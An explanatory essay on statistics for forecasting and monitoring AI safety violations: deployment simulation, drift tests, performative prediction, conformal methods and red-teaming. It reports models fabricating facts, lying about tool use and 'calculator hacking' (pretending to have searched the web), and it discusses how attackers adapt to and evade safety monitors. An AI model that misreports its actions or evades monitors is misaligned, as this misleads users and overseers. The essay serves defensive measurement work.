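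Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases, but some errors were far larger. The table shows violations per 100,000 turns for six of the GPT-5.4 categories.

| Category | GPT-5.2 rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
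| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The simulation predicted a fall, but the rate more than tripled.

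Overall, the simulation did not beat the simple forecast that every rate would stay where it was under GPT-5.2. The registered test scored a forecast $p$ by how improbable it made the observed count of $K$ violations in $N$ turns:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\big[K\ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\big]$$

The simulation had the lower (better) score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score, which common categories dominate, was slightly worse. Its large loss on fabricated facts nearly cancelled its large gain on lying about tools, and its loss on calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. The one-sided test gave no evidence of an improvement ($p = 0.657$). The same test had given 0.199 before the researchers corrected a transcription error in the GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts.

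The simulation had a smaller multiplicative error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues suggest that a fixed bias in the simulation matters most where little has changed. But a developer doesn't know before a release which categories will change, so they can't use the simulation only for those.

A separate test compared the simulation's forecast rates with those derived from Challenging Prompts. The simulation did better in six of nine categories ($p = 0.047$). Williams and colleagues do not count this as confirmation, because they corrected the benchmark's forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

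### A forward test with a 40-day gap

The GPT-5.2 conversations end on 31 January 2026, and the measurement of GPT-5.4 starts on 12 March. The GPT-5.4 forecast is therefore a forward test across a 40-day gap and a change of model. The gaps in the retrospective tests were only one and two days.

This gap makes the conversations used for the forecast older, which tests whether January's traffic can represent March's. The gap isn't necessary to prevent leakage, because the forecast is a plain average.

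Williams and colleagues separated the effect of older traffic from that of imperfect replay. Write $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ for the violation rate when GPT-5.4 answers conversations from the GPT-5.2 period, $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ for the rate when it answers conversations from its own period, and $r(5.4)$ for its real rate. Then

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}}_{\text{traffic shift}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{imperfect replay}}$$

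With perfect replay, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so imperfect replay must account for a factor of at least 8 in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replayed responses and the software that served users, which they have since fixed.

Tools are a harder problem because a replayed agent may need files or web pages that have since changed. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding-agent sessions by OpenAI employees, a language model imitated the tools' responses. Another model mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time when the imitating model had access to the original session, the matching code, past tool responses and read-only network services. Guessing would give 50%. Without that access, the figure was 11.6%.

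The factor of 2.5 is encouraging for a 40-day gap, but it comes from one release and one two-week measurement period. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do, such as access to new tools. Even 2.5 is a large error for a safety estimate, since the actual rate could be 50 violations per 100,000 when the forecast was 20.

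Violation rates also changed while the same model stayed in use. Williams and colleagues found that the median variation in weekly rates within a deployment was larger than the median change from one deployment to the next, although for the most variable quarter of categories, the change between deployments was larger. They conclude that sampling only the most recent conversations might have improved the forecasts.

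Updates to the system prompt and other adjustments confound this comparison, because they change the system within a single deployment. Chance may also explain part of the result. If the weekly rates for GPT-5 come from its sample of about 200,000 conversations over 14 weeks, each week has about 14,000. A category with 5 violations per 100,000 turns would then average less than one violation a week, and its weekly rate would fluctuate even if nothing had changed.

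Comparing forecasts across releases also requires a stable measuring procedure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that changes to the simulation had made a fair check of the earlier GPT-5.5 forecasts infeasible. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI instead compared two simulations on GPT-5.5 traffic, one with each model. Errors common to both simulations and shocks that affect the traffic then largely cancel. The comparison predicted about the same amount of harmful content overall, with significant changes in only two categories, a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content and a roughly 40% fall in disallowed mental health responses. OpenAI used a significance level of 0.1 and did not correct for testing several categories, so with ten categories and no real changes, up to one would appear significant on average. OpenAI still used the method in September 2026, when its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)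 included forecasts based on internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent.

### Error bars and the smallest detectable rate

The binomial error bars that Williams and colleagues give are reasonable with respect to dependence within users. Suppose a system handles a billion turns in two weeks and the developer randomly samples 700,000. If one user sends a burst of 50 harmful turns, the chance that the sample includes two or more of them is below 0.1%.

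It does not account for common shocks, which affect many conversations at once. The observed harassment rate of 63.4 per 100,000 has a binomial standard error of about 3. If weekly rates varied independently by 30% around their long-run average, a two-week estimate of that average would have a standard error of about 14.

Binomial error bars also don't account for errors in the simulation. If the harassment forecast of 36.5 came from 200,000 replayed conversations, its binomial 95% interval would run from about 28 to 45, far below the observed rate.

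The researchers also calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour must be for the audit to find it. They assumed that the audit notices any type that occurs at least ten times in the sample, and that there are at most ten new types. To keep the total chance of missing any of them below 5%, they allowed each a chance of $0.05/10 = 0.005$. The threshold $\theta$ is the smallest rate at which

$$P\big[\mathrm{Binomial}(N, \theta) < 10\big] \le 0.005$$

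With $N = 700{,}000$, the sample must contain 20 occurrences on average to make fewer than ten this unlikely, so the threshold is $20/700{,}000$, or 2.86 per 100,000. The audit found no new type in GPT-5.4's traffic. The only evidence that it can find one is calculator hacking, which, according to a retrospective test, it would have caught before the release of GPT-5.1.

Now suppose that occurrences reach the sample in independent bursts of five. Fewer than ten occurrences then means at most one burst. If $\mu$ bursts are expected, the probability of at most one is $e^{-\mu}(1+\mu)$, which falls to 0.005 at $\mu \approx 7.43$. That is about 37 occurrences on average, so the threshold rises to about 5.3 per 100,000. The higher threshold would suit a log in which the developer grades whole conversations. If turns were sampled at random instead, few bursts would reach the sample intact, and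 the threshold would stay close to 2.86 per 100,000.

A common shock can invalidate the calculation no matter how the developer samples. If a misbehaviour appears only when an outside search service fails, and the service fails in half of all two-week periods, an audit of a single two-week period will miss the misbehaviour at least half the time.

### A test with conversations two to three years old

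WildChat allows a test over a much longer time gap. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 to replay 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting forecasts differed from the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent OpenAI traffic. For a given category, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

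*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. Although the conversations were two to three years old, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rates. That is a wide margin, but the rates ranged over four orders of magnitude. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on the old conversations at about the rate seen in deployment, although the models that originally answered them predate this behaviour.

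The forecasts were worst where usage had changed most. For six categories related to agents, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the other categories. WildChat contains few conversations involving agents. About two-thirds of the conversations in the sample had at most two user turns, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

The difference between 2.44 and 1.75 doesn't measure the effect of age alone, because WildChat also had different users. Hicke and Tomlinson found that its users resembled the most active Copilot users and describe its population as extremely unusual. Even recent conversations from this group might have given worse forecasts than OpenAI's own traffic.

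### Checking a log for drift

A developer can start by plotting the weekly violation rate for each category and model version, along with the mix of topics and the share of new users. The overall rate can stay constant while two categories move in opposite directions. Marking each change to the model, system prompt or grader on the plot helps explain sudden jumps.

A change-point test estimates when a rate changed and whether chance could explain the difference. One simple version adds up the deviations from the average. Suppose an invented log has 100,000 turns a week, and eight weeks contain these numbers of violations:

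| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 100 | 95 | 105 | 98 | 102 | 130 | 140 | 134 |
| Running sum of deviations from 113 | −13 | −31 | −39 | −54 | −65 | −48 | −21 | 0 |

The running sum is farthest from zero after week 5, so that is the estimated time of the change. To test whether there was a change, the analyst divides the sum's distance from zero at that point, 65, by $\sqrt{8 \times 113} \approx 30$, the standard deviation of the total count if turns are independent. The result is 2.16, above the 5% critical value of 1.36, though that critical value is only approximate for such a short series.

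But this test assumes independent turns. With a design effect of 3, the statistic falls to 1.25 and the change is no longer significant. A real change would inflate a design effect estimated from the same eight weeks, so earlier weeks with a stable system are a better source, if the developer has them. Long memory also causes false alarms, because its slow swings look like lasting changes. When violations are rare, a missed change is more likely than a false alarm, because the rate can double from 3 to 6 per 100,000 without producing enough cases for a test to detect the change.

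A change-point test also doesn't show whether the traffic or the system changed. Deployment Simulation suggests a way to separate the two, though using it as a routine check is a proposal. The developer would keep a fixed sample of old conversation openings and replay it on the live system every week. A change in the violation rate on this sample would probably mean that the system had changed, while a change only in real traffic would probably mean that the users or their requests had. The comparison requires the same graders throughout, and the fixed sample will gradually become outdated.

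Once there is evidence of drift, the developer can give recent records more weight or use only a recent window. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025) describes the choice of window as a trade-off between bias and variance. Suppose the violation rate rises by 3 per 100,000 each week, and each weekly estimate has a standard error of 10. The typical error in forecasting next week's rate from the average of recent weeks is:

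| Window | Typical error if the rate is rising | Typical error if the rate is constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 10.4 | 10.0 |
| 3 weeks | 8.3 | 5.8 |
| 8 weeks | 14.0 | 3.5 |

Three weeks is the best window for this rate of drift, but the developer doesn't know the rate in advance. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) describes a method that uses the data to choose the window when estimating a model's current error. The method can also compare two models by estimating the difference between their errors. When violations are rare, a short window may contain too few of them to guide the choice of window.

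Recency weighting only partly fixes blocked cross-validation. In the 12-week example, giving all the weight to the last three weeks would produce the correct 15% for next week, but it still wouldn't reveal the 40% in week 10, because the monitor would have trained on later attacks.

Recent data can also predict future usage poorly when usage is seasonal. For a course assistant, last year's exam weeks may resemble the coming exam weeks more closely than last week does. Williams and colleagues chose a long sampling window partly to be robust to seasonal changes, but later suspected that recent traffic would have worked better. A developer with less than a year of logs has little evidence for choosing between a long window and recent data.

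## What happens when users adapt to the safeguards?

Students will send a course assistant more questions before exams whichever safety monitor the developer uses. This kind of usage drift doesn't depend on the safeguards, but some users do respond to them. When a monitor blocks a request, the user may reword it, open a second account or try another company's model. A new monitor therefore changes the traffic, and logs recorded before it was installed contain none of the reactions to it.

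### Traffic that depends on the monitor

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a framework for predictions that change what they predict. For example, if a bank expects an applicant to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The framework describes such effects with a map $D(\cdot)$, where $D(\theta)$ is the distribution of the data while model $\theta$ is in use. It includes cases where people change their behaviour to get a better decision, and the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also includes adversarial attacks.

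Suppose a developer has a log of harmful turns from the time of monitor $\theta_0$ and wants to replace it with $\theta_1$. Write $\ell(Z;\theta)$ for the loss of monitor $\theta$ on turn $Z$, which is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. The developer needs the performative risk, which is the new monitor's loss on the traffic it will itself bring about:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta_1) = \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_1)}\,\ell(Z;\theta_1)$$

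Blocked cross-validation estimates what Perdomo and colleagues call the decoupled risk, which is the new monitor's loss on the old monitor's traffic:

$$\mathrm{DPR}(\theta_0,\theta_1) = \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_0)}\,\ell(Z;\theta_1)$$

The two can differ by as much as the total variation distance between $D(\theta_0)$ and $D(\theta_1)$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) uses the same distance to bound how much a statistical guarantee can weaken when the distribution changes. This difference doesn't depend on the gap or the block length. A wide gap can make test and training data nearly independent, but every block still comes from $D(\theta_0)$, so the difference would remain even with an endless log of independent records.

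In a hypothetical case, attackers can phrase harmful requests in style A or style B. The old monitor misses 60% of A and 20% of B, so most attackers use A, which makes up 90% of the harmful turns in the log. The new monitor misses 5% of A and 50% of B. Its miss rate on the log is $0.9 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 50\% = 9.5\%$. After the release, half of the attackers who used A switch to B, so B makes up 55% of harmful turns. The new monitor's miss rate rises to $0.45 \times 5\% + 0.55 \times 50\% \approx 30\%$.

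The improvement over the old monitor, which missed 56% of the logged turns, also looks larger in the log than it is. The miss rate appears to fall by 46.5 percentage points, but the actual drop is about 26. The two figures differ because attackers had adapted to the old monitor but had not yet had a chance to adapt to the new one.

Retraining on the new traffic sometimes solves the problem. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if changes in the model affect the data weakly enough and the loss function is well behaved. A log collected after convergence comes from the distribution that the stable model will face in use. But they also give an example with no stable model, in which the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least 1/2, and 1 whenever it predicts less. Retraining then produces models that alternate between predicting 0 and predicting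 1. Cross-validation on each log would give an error of zero, however the analyst split it, but every new model would be completely wrong once it was in use.

Even this framework may be too optimistic for safety monitors. It assumes that using the same model at two different times produces the same distribution, but attackers learn and share what they learn. An unchanged monitor may therefore receive traffic that is harder to judge in its second year than in its first.

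Strong reactions also limit what any statistical method can guarantee. Mahrous and Di Pietro studied prediction sets, which list possible labels for a case and should include the true one with a chosen probability. They write $L$ for the most the distribution can shift, in total variation, per unit of change in the model. If $L \ge 1$, only a method that lists every label can guarantee the chosen probability at the stable point in every such environment. Their proof uses two environments that produce almost the same data under any given model but have stable points at opposite extremes. If $L < 1$, a guarantee is possible but requires about $1/(1-L)^2$ times as much data, or 100 times as much at $L = 0.9$. For a real monitor, $L$ is unknown, and its value depends on how the analyst measures the distance between two monitors.

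### Sixty clean weeks

If a developer has graded 60 weeks of traffic and found no serious violations, every block of this log has a rate of zero, regardless of its length or the gap around it.

The developer can bound the risk for week 61 if the 61 weeks are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. As Gibbs and Candès explain in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), the newest of several exchangeable values is equally likely to have any rank among them, so the chance that week 61 is the only one with a serious violation is at most 1/61, or about 1.6%. This is the chance, judged in advance, of 60 clean weeks followed by a bad one, not the chance of a bad week given that 60 clean ones have already happened. It also doesn't limit how bad that week could be.

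Discovering a new attack breaks exchangeability because the attack can't appear before someone finds it, but may appear in every week afterwards. The number of clean weeks also doesn't measure how much effort people put into attacks. Suppose people spend 10 hours a week looking for a way past the monitor, and each hour has a 1 in 2,000 chance of success. The chance that the first 60 weeks are all clean is $e^{-600/2000} \approx 74\%$. Then the developer adds a feature that makes the system more attractive to attackers, and they spend 1,000 hours on it in week 61. The chance of a discovery that week is $1 - e^{-1000/2000} \approx 39\%$. The chance of 60 clean weeks followed by a bad one is therefore 29%, far above the 1.6% maximum that exchangeability implies.

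An attack can spread once people start to share it. Suppose weeks 61 to 64 set new records of 2, 4, 8 and 16 violations. If the weeks were exchangeable, the probability of four such records would be at most $1/(61 \times 62 \times 63 \times 64)$, or about 1 in 15 million. By week 64 the developer would have good reason to drop the assumption of exchangeability, but the attack would already have spread.

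### One actor with many accounts

Splitting a log by user works only if different accounts belong to different people. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns that collected Claude's answers to train other models. Together they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the collection traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Many of these exchanges would look harmless to a grader, but harmful campaigns could use similar networks.

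If a developer split the 24,000 accounts at random into five groups, each group would almost certainly contain accounts from all three campaigns. A monitor trained on four of the groups and tested on the fifth would then be tested on campaigns that were also in its training data.

Error bars clustered by account would also be far too narrow. If a monitor catches all 24,000 accounts, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.0125% on the share it misses. But if campaigns are the independent units, there are only three, and the bound rises to $1 - 0.05^{1/3} \approx 63\%$.

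A developer can reduce the problem by merging accounts that share payment methods or have coordinated timing, two of the signs Anthropic reports. This works only for networks the developer has found. An account can also contain requests from several organisations, so merging accounts may combine unrelated actors.

Misuse campaigns can also return through new accounts or move to other models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a campaign with over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. After the company banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. In a log, such accounts can look like thousands of new users. Another actor switched to models whose safeguards it considered weaker. Such a switch can lower the original model's violation rate even though the misuse continues elsewhere.

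OpenAI has reported similar patterns. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a returning influence operation that appeared to use several AI models, and the 2026 report of the same title adds that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform. Later in 2026, OpenAI covered two clusters of accounts in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* and two more influence operations in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*.

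Users can react in less time than a weekly analysis covers. When Anthropic released a new model during one of the three earlier campaigns, the operators redirected nearly half of their traffic to it within 24 hours.

None of these reports shows how common coordinated misuse is. Anthropic states that its cases are not typical and were chosen for being notable and novel. In a separate analysis, Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Its automated safeguards and investigators had found all of them, so a miss rate calculated from these accounts would leave out the accounts that nobody found.

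### Why blocked estimates are still useful

Most violations may come from people who aren't trying to defeat a safeguard, though there appears to be no published figure for their share. A model can fabricate facts in reply to an ordinary question, for example, and in OpenAI's measurements GPT-5.4 fabricated facts about five times as often as it produced harassment.

Suppose a system has 100 violations per 100,000 turns, of which 90 come from ordinary use and 10 from users who adapt to the safeguards. If violations by adapting users triple, the overall rate rises only to 120. If those users had instead accounted for 90 of the original 100, it would rise to 280. A blocked estimate is therefore more reliable for categories such as fabricated facts than for those in which nearly every violation is deliberate.

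Held-out blocks also show how well a monitor detects new campaigns. In the earlier example, it missed 40% of harmful turns from new campaigns and 5% from familiar ones. Determined attackers will probably do better than 40%, because they can keep trying. If each new variant of an attack has an independent 40% chance of getting past the monitor, at least one of three variants succeeds 78% of the time, and at least one of ten succeeds 99% of the time. But a 40% miss rate on new campaigns is already a serious weakness before anyone has adapted to the monitor, and random folds would have hidden it.

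### Adaptive conformal inference

Some methods work without stationarity but guarantee less. Gibbs and Candès proposed one called adaptive conformal inference. Suppose a developer sets an upper limit each day for the next day's violation rate, and wants the limit to fail on a share $\alpha = 10\%$ of days. The method sets the limit from the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile of past forecast errors and then updates $\alpha_t$:

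$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the limit failed and 0 if it held, and $\gamma$ is the step size. A failure raises the next limit, and a success lowers it a little. If $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the limit becomes infinite and cannot fail, which stops $\alpha_t$ from falling much further. Write $F_T$ for the share of the first $T$ days on which the limit failed. Adding up the updates gives

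$$|F_T-\alpha| \le \frac{1}{T}\Big(1+\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)}{\gamma}\Big)$$

The result holds for any sequence of data, including data from users who react to the limits. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of stock-market volatility with $\gamma = 0.005$. Over two-year windows, its failure rate stayed within the range that chance would produce around the 10% target. A version with a fixed $\alpha$ failed badly for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

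For daily limits, however, the guarantee takes a long time to become useful. With $\gamma = 0.005$ and $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, the right-hand side is $181/T$, which is still about 50 percentage points after a year. It would take 18,100 days, or about 50 years, to fall to one point. Raising the step size $\gamma$ to 0.05 reduces it to about 5 points after a year, but makes the limits less stable.

The method also reacts only after a failure. If a new attack starts when $\alpha_t = 0.1$, the limit could fail 23 days in a row before it becomes infinite, or 3 days with the larger step size. A 10% failure rate allows about 36 failures a year, and these could all fall on the days when attacks occur. The method treats a day that barely exceeds the limit the same as one that exceeds it a hundredfold.

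Later versions address some of these problems. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods without requiring the analyst to know the size of the shift. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) is designed to react faster, but it still guarantees coverage only on average over the long run.

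Gui, Barber and Ma show in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) that controlling that average too tightly worsens the daily limits. If daily outcomes are independent, a perfectly calibrated limit with a 10% failure rate fails on an average of 36.5 days a year, with a standard deviation of 5.7 days. A method that must keep the count closer to 36.5 has to depart from the best limit on some days. They prove that, on independent data, a method can keep the average error within about $1/\sqrt T$ of its target without raising the order of the cumulative error, but that tighter control raises it.

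Adaptive conformal inference also requires feedback after each prediction on whether it was right. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for systems that either make a prediction or obtain the true label, such as a monitor that takes little compute and passes some inputs to a human or a stronger model. Over a million turns, the method needs labels for about 1%. Its guarantee holds for any stream of data fixed in advance, even a hostile one, but not when users choose each request after seeing how the system handled the last. A prediction set can also meet the guarantee by containing both "safe" and "unsafe", which gives a reviewer no information.

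### Loosening a safeguard in steps

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, make an explicit allowance for users' reactions. The developer starts with a threshold that prevents all misses, for example by sending every turn to a reviewer, and then loosens it in steps. With $\lambda$ for the threshold, where a higher value is stricter, the procedure permits a move from $\lambda_{\text{old}}$ to $\lambda$ if

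$$\hat R(\lambda_{\text{old}},\lambda) + c + \tau(\lambda_{\text{old}}-\lambda) \le \alpha$$

The first term is the new threshold's miss rate on traffic logged under the old threshold. The second, $c$, is a margin for sampling error, and the third is a margin for users' reactions to the change of threshold.

Suppose the target $\alpha$ is 5%, $c$ is one percentage point and $\tau = 0.2$. If lowering the threshold by 0.05 gives a measured miss rate of 2.5%, the total is $2.5 + 1 + 1 = 4.5\%$ and the developer can go ahead. If lowering it by 0.1 gives 3%, the total is $3 + 1 + 2 = 6\%$, which is too high.

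With high probability, this procedure keeps the true miss rate below the target at every step, but only if $\tau$ is larger than the strength of users' reactions. The developer has to guess that strength from knowledge of the problem. Users must also have finished reacting before the developer collects the next sample, and attackers may take longer. Li and colleagues tested the procedure on credit default predictions, where people may react quite differently from those trying to get past a monitor.

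### Confidence sequences

A developer who checks an ordinary confidence interval every day and acts as soon as it looks alarming will raise too many false alarms. A confidence sequence avoids this by giving an interval after each new record, with a chosen probability that all the intervals are correct at once. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, developed versions that work under broad conditions.

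When the violation rate changes over time, the sequence in *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) covers the average rate up to the present:

$$\tilde\mu_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\mu_i$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the expected value of record $i$ given the earlier ones. Suppose the rate is 10 per 100,000 turns for 60 weeks, then jumps to 610 in week 61 because of a new attack. With equal traffic each week, the average over all 61 weeks is about 20. An interval around 20 would be correct for the average, although the current rate is about 30 times as high. The interval also does not predict the rate in week 62.

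### What adversarial testing adds

A log can't contain an attack that nobody has tried. In adversarial testing, also called red-teaming, people or automated systems try to make a safeguard fail. They can attack a new monitor before its release, when the log contains only users' reactions to earlier monitors. A single success proves that the safeguard can fail, without any assumption about stationarity or exchangeability.

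Adversarial inputs can be much harder to classify than ordinary ones. In experiments by Skalse and colleagues, a classifier correctly classified 78.5% of plain safety prompts but only 59.1% of adversarially rewritten ones.

If a share $a$ of all turns in deployment are attempts at an attack and a share $s$ of the attempts succeed, the attack adds $a \times s$ to the violation rate. Such tests estimate $s$ but not $a$, which may also rise once people learn that the attack works. If testers succeed in 30% of attempts, for example, the attack adds 3 violations per 100,000 turns when one turn in 10,000 is an attempt, and 300 when one turn in 100 is.

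Even $s$ depends on how the testers work. If they stop after their first success on the 50th attempt, their success rate is 2%. If they then repeat the successful prompt 50 times and it works every time, the rate rises to 51%.

A safeguard that blocks every attack in a test may still let some through in use. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper confidence bound of 3% on the chance that any one attempt succeeds. An attacker with a 3% chance per attempt would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The bound applies only to attempts like those the testers made, and outsiders may try other methods.

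The effort needed to find an attack may be more informative than the success rate. If skilled testers need 2,000 hours on average, and outsiders are equally skilled and spend 1,000 hours a week, the developer should expect a discovery about every two weeks. The developer could not have learned this from sixty weeks without a discovery if outsiders had made little effort in that time. Any estimate of outside effort would be rough, since much of it may take place on other platforms.

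Testers should search for attacks from scratch on each monitor they compare. Prompts that defeated the old monitor tend to make its replacement look better than it is, just as the log did in the example with styles A and B. After the release, the developer can search the log for attempts at the attacks the testers found and estimate $a$ from them. That estimate will leave out any attempts the search doesn't find.
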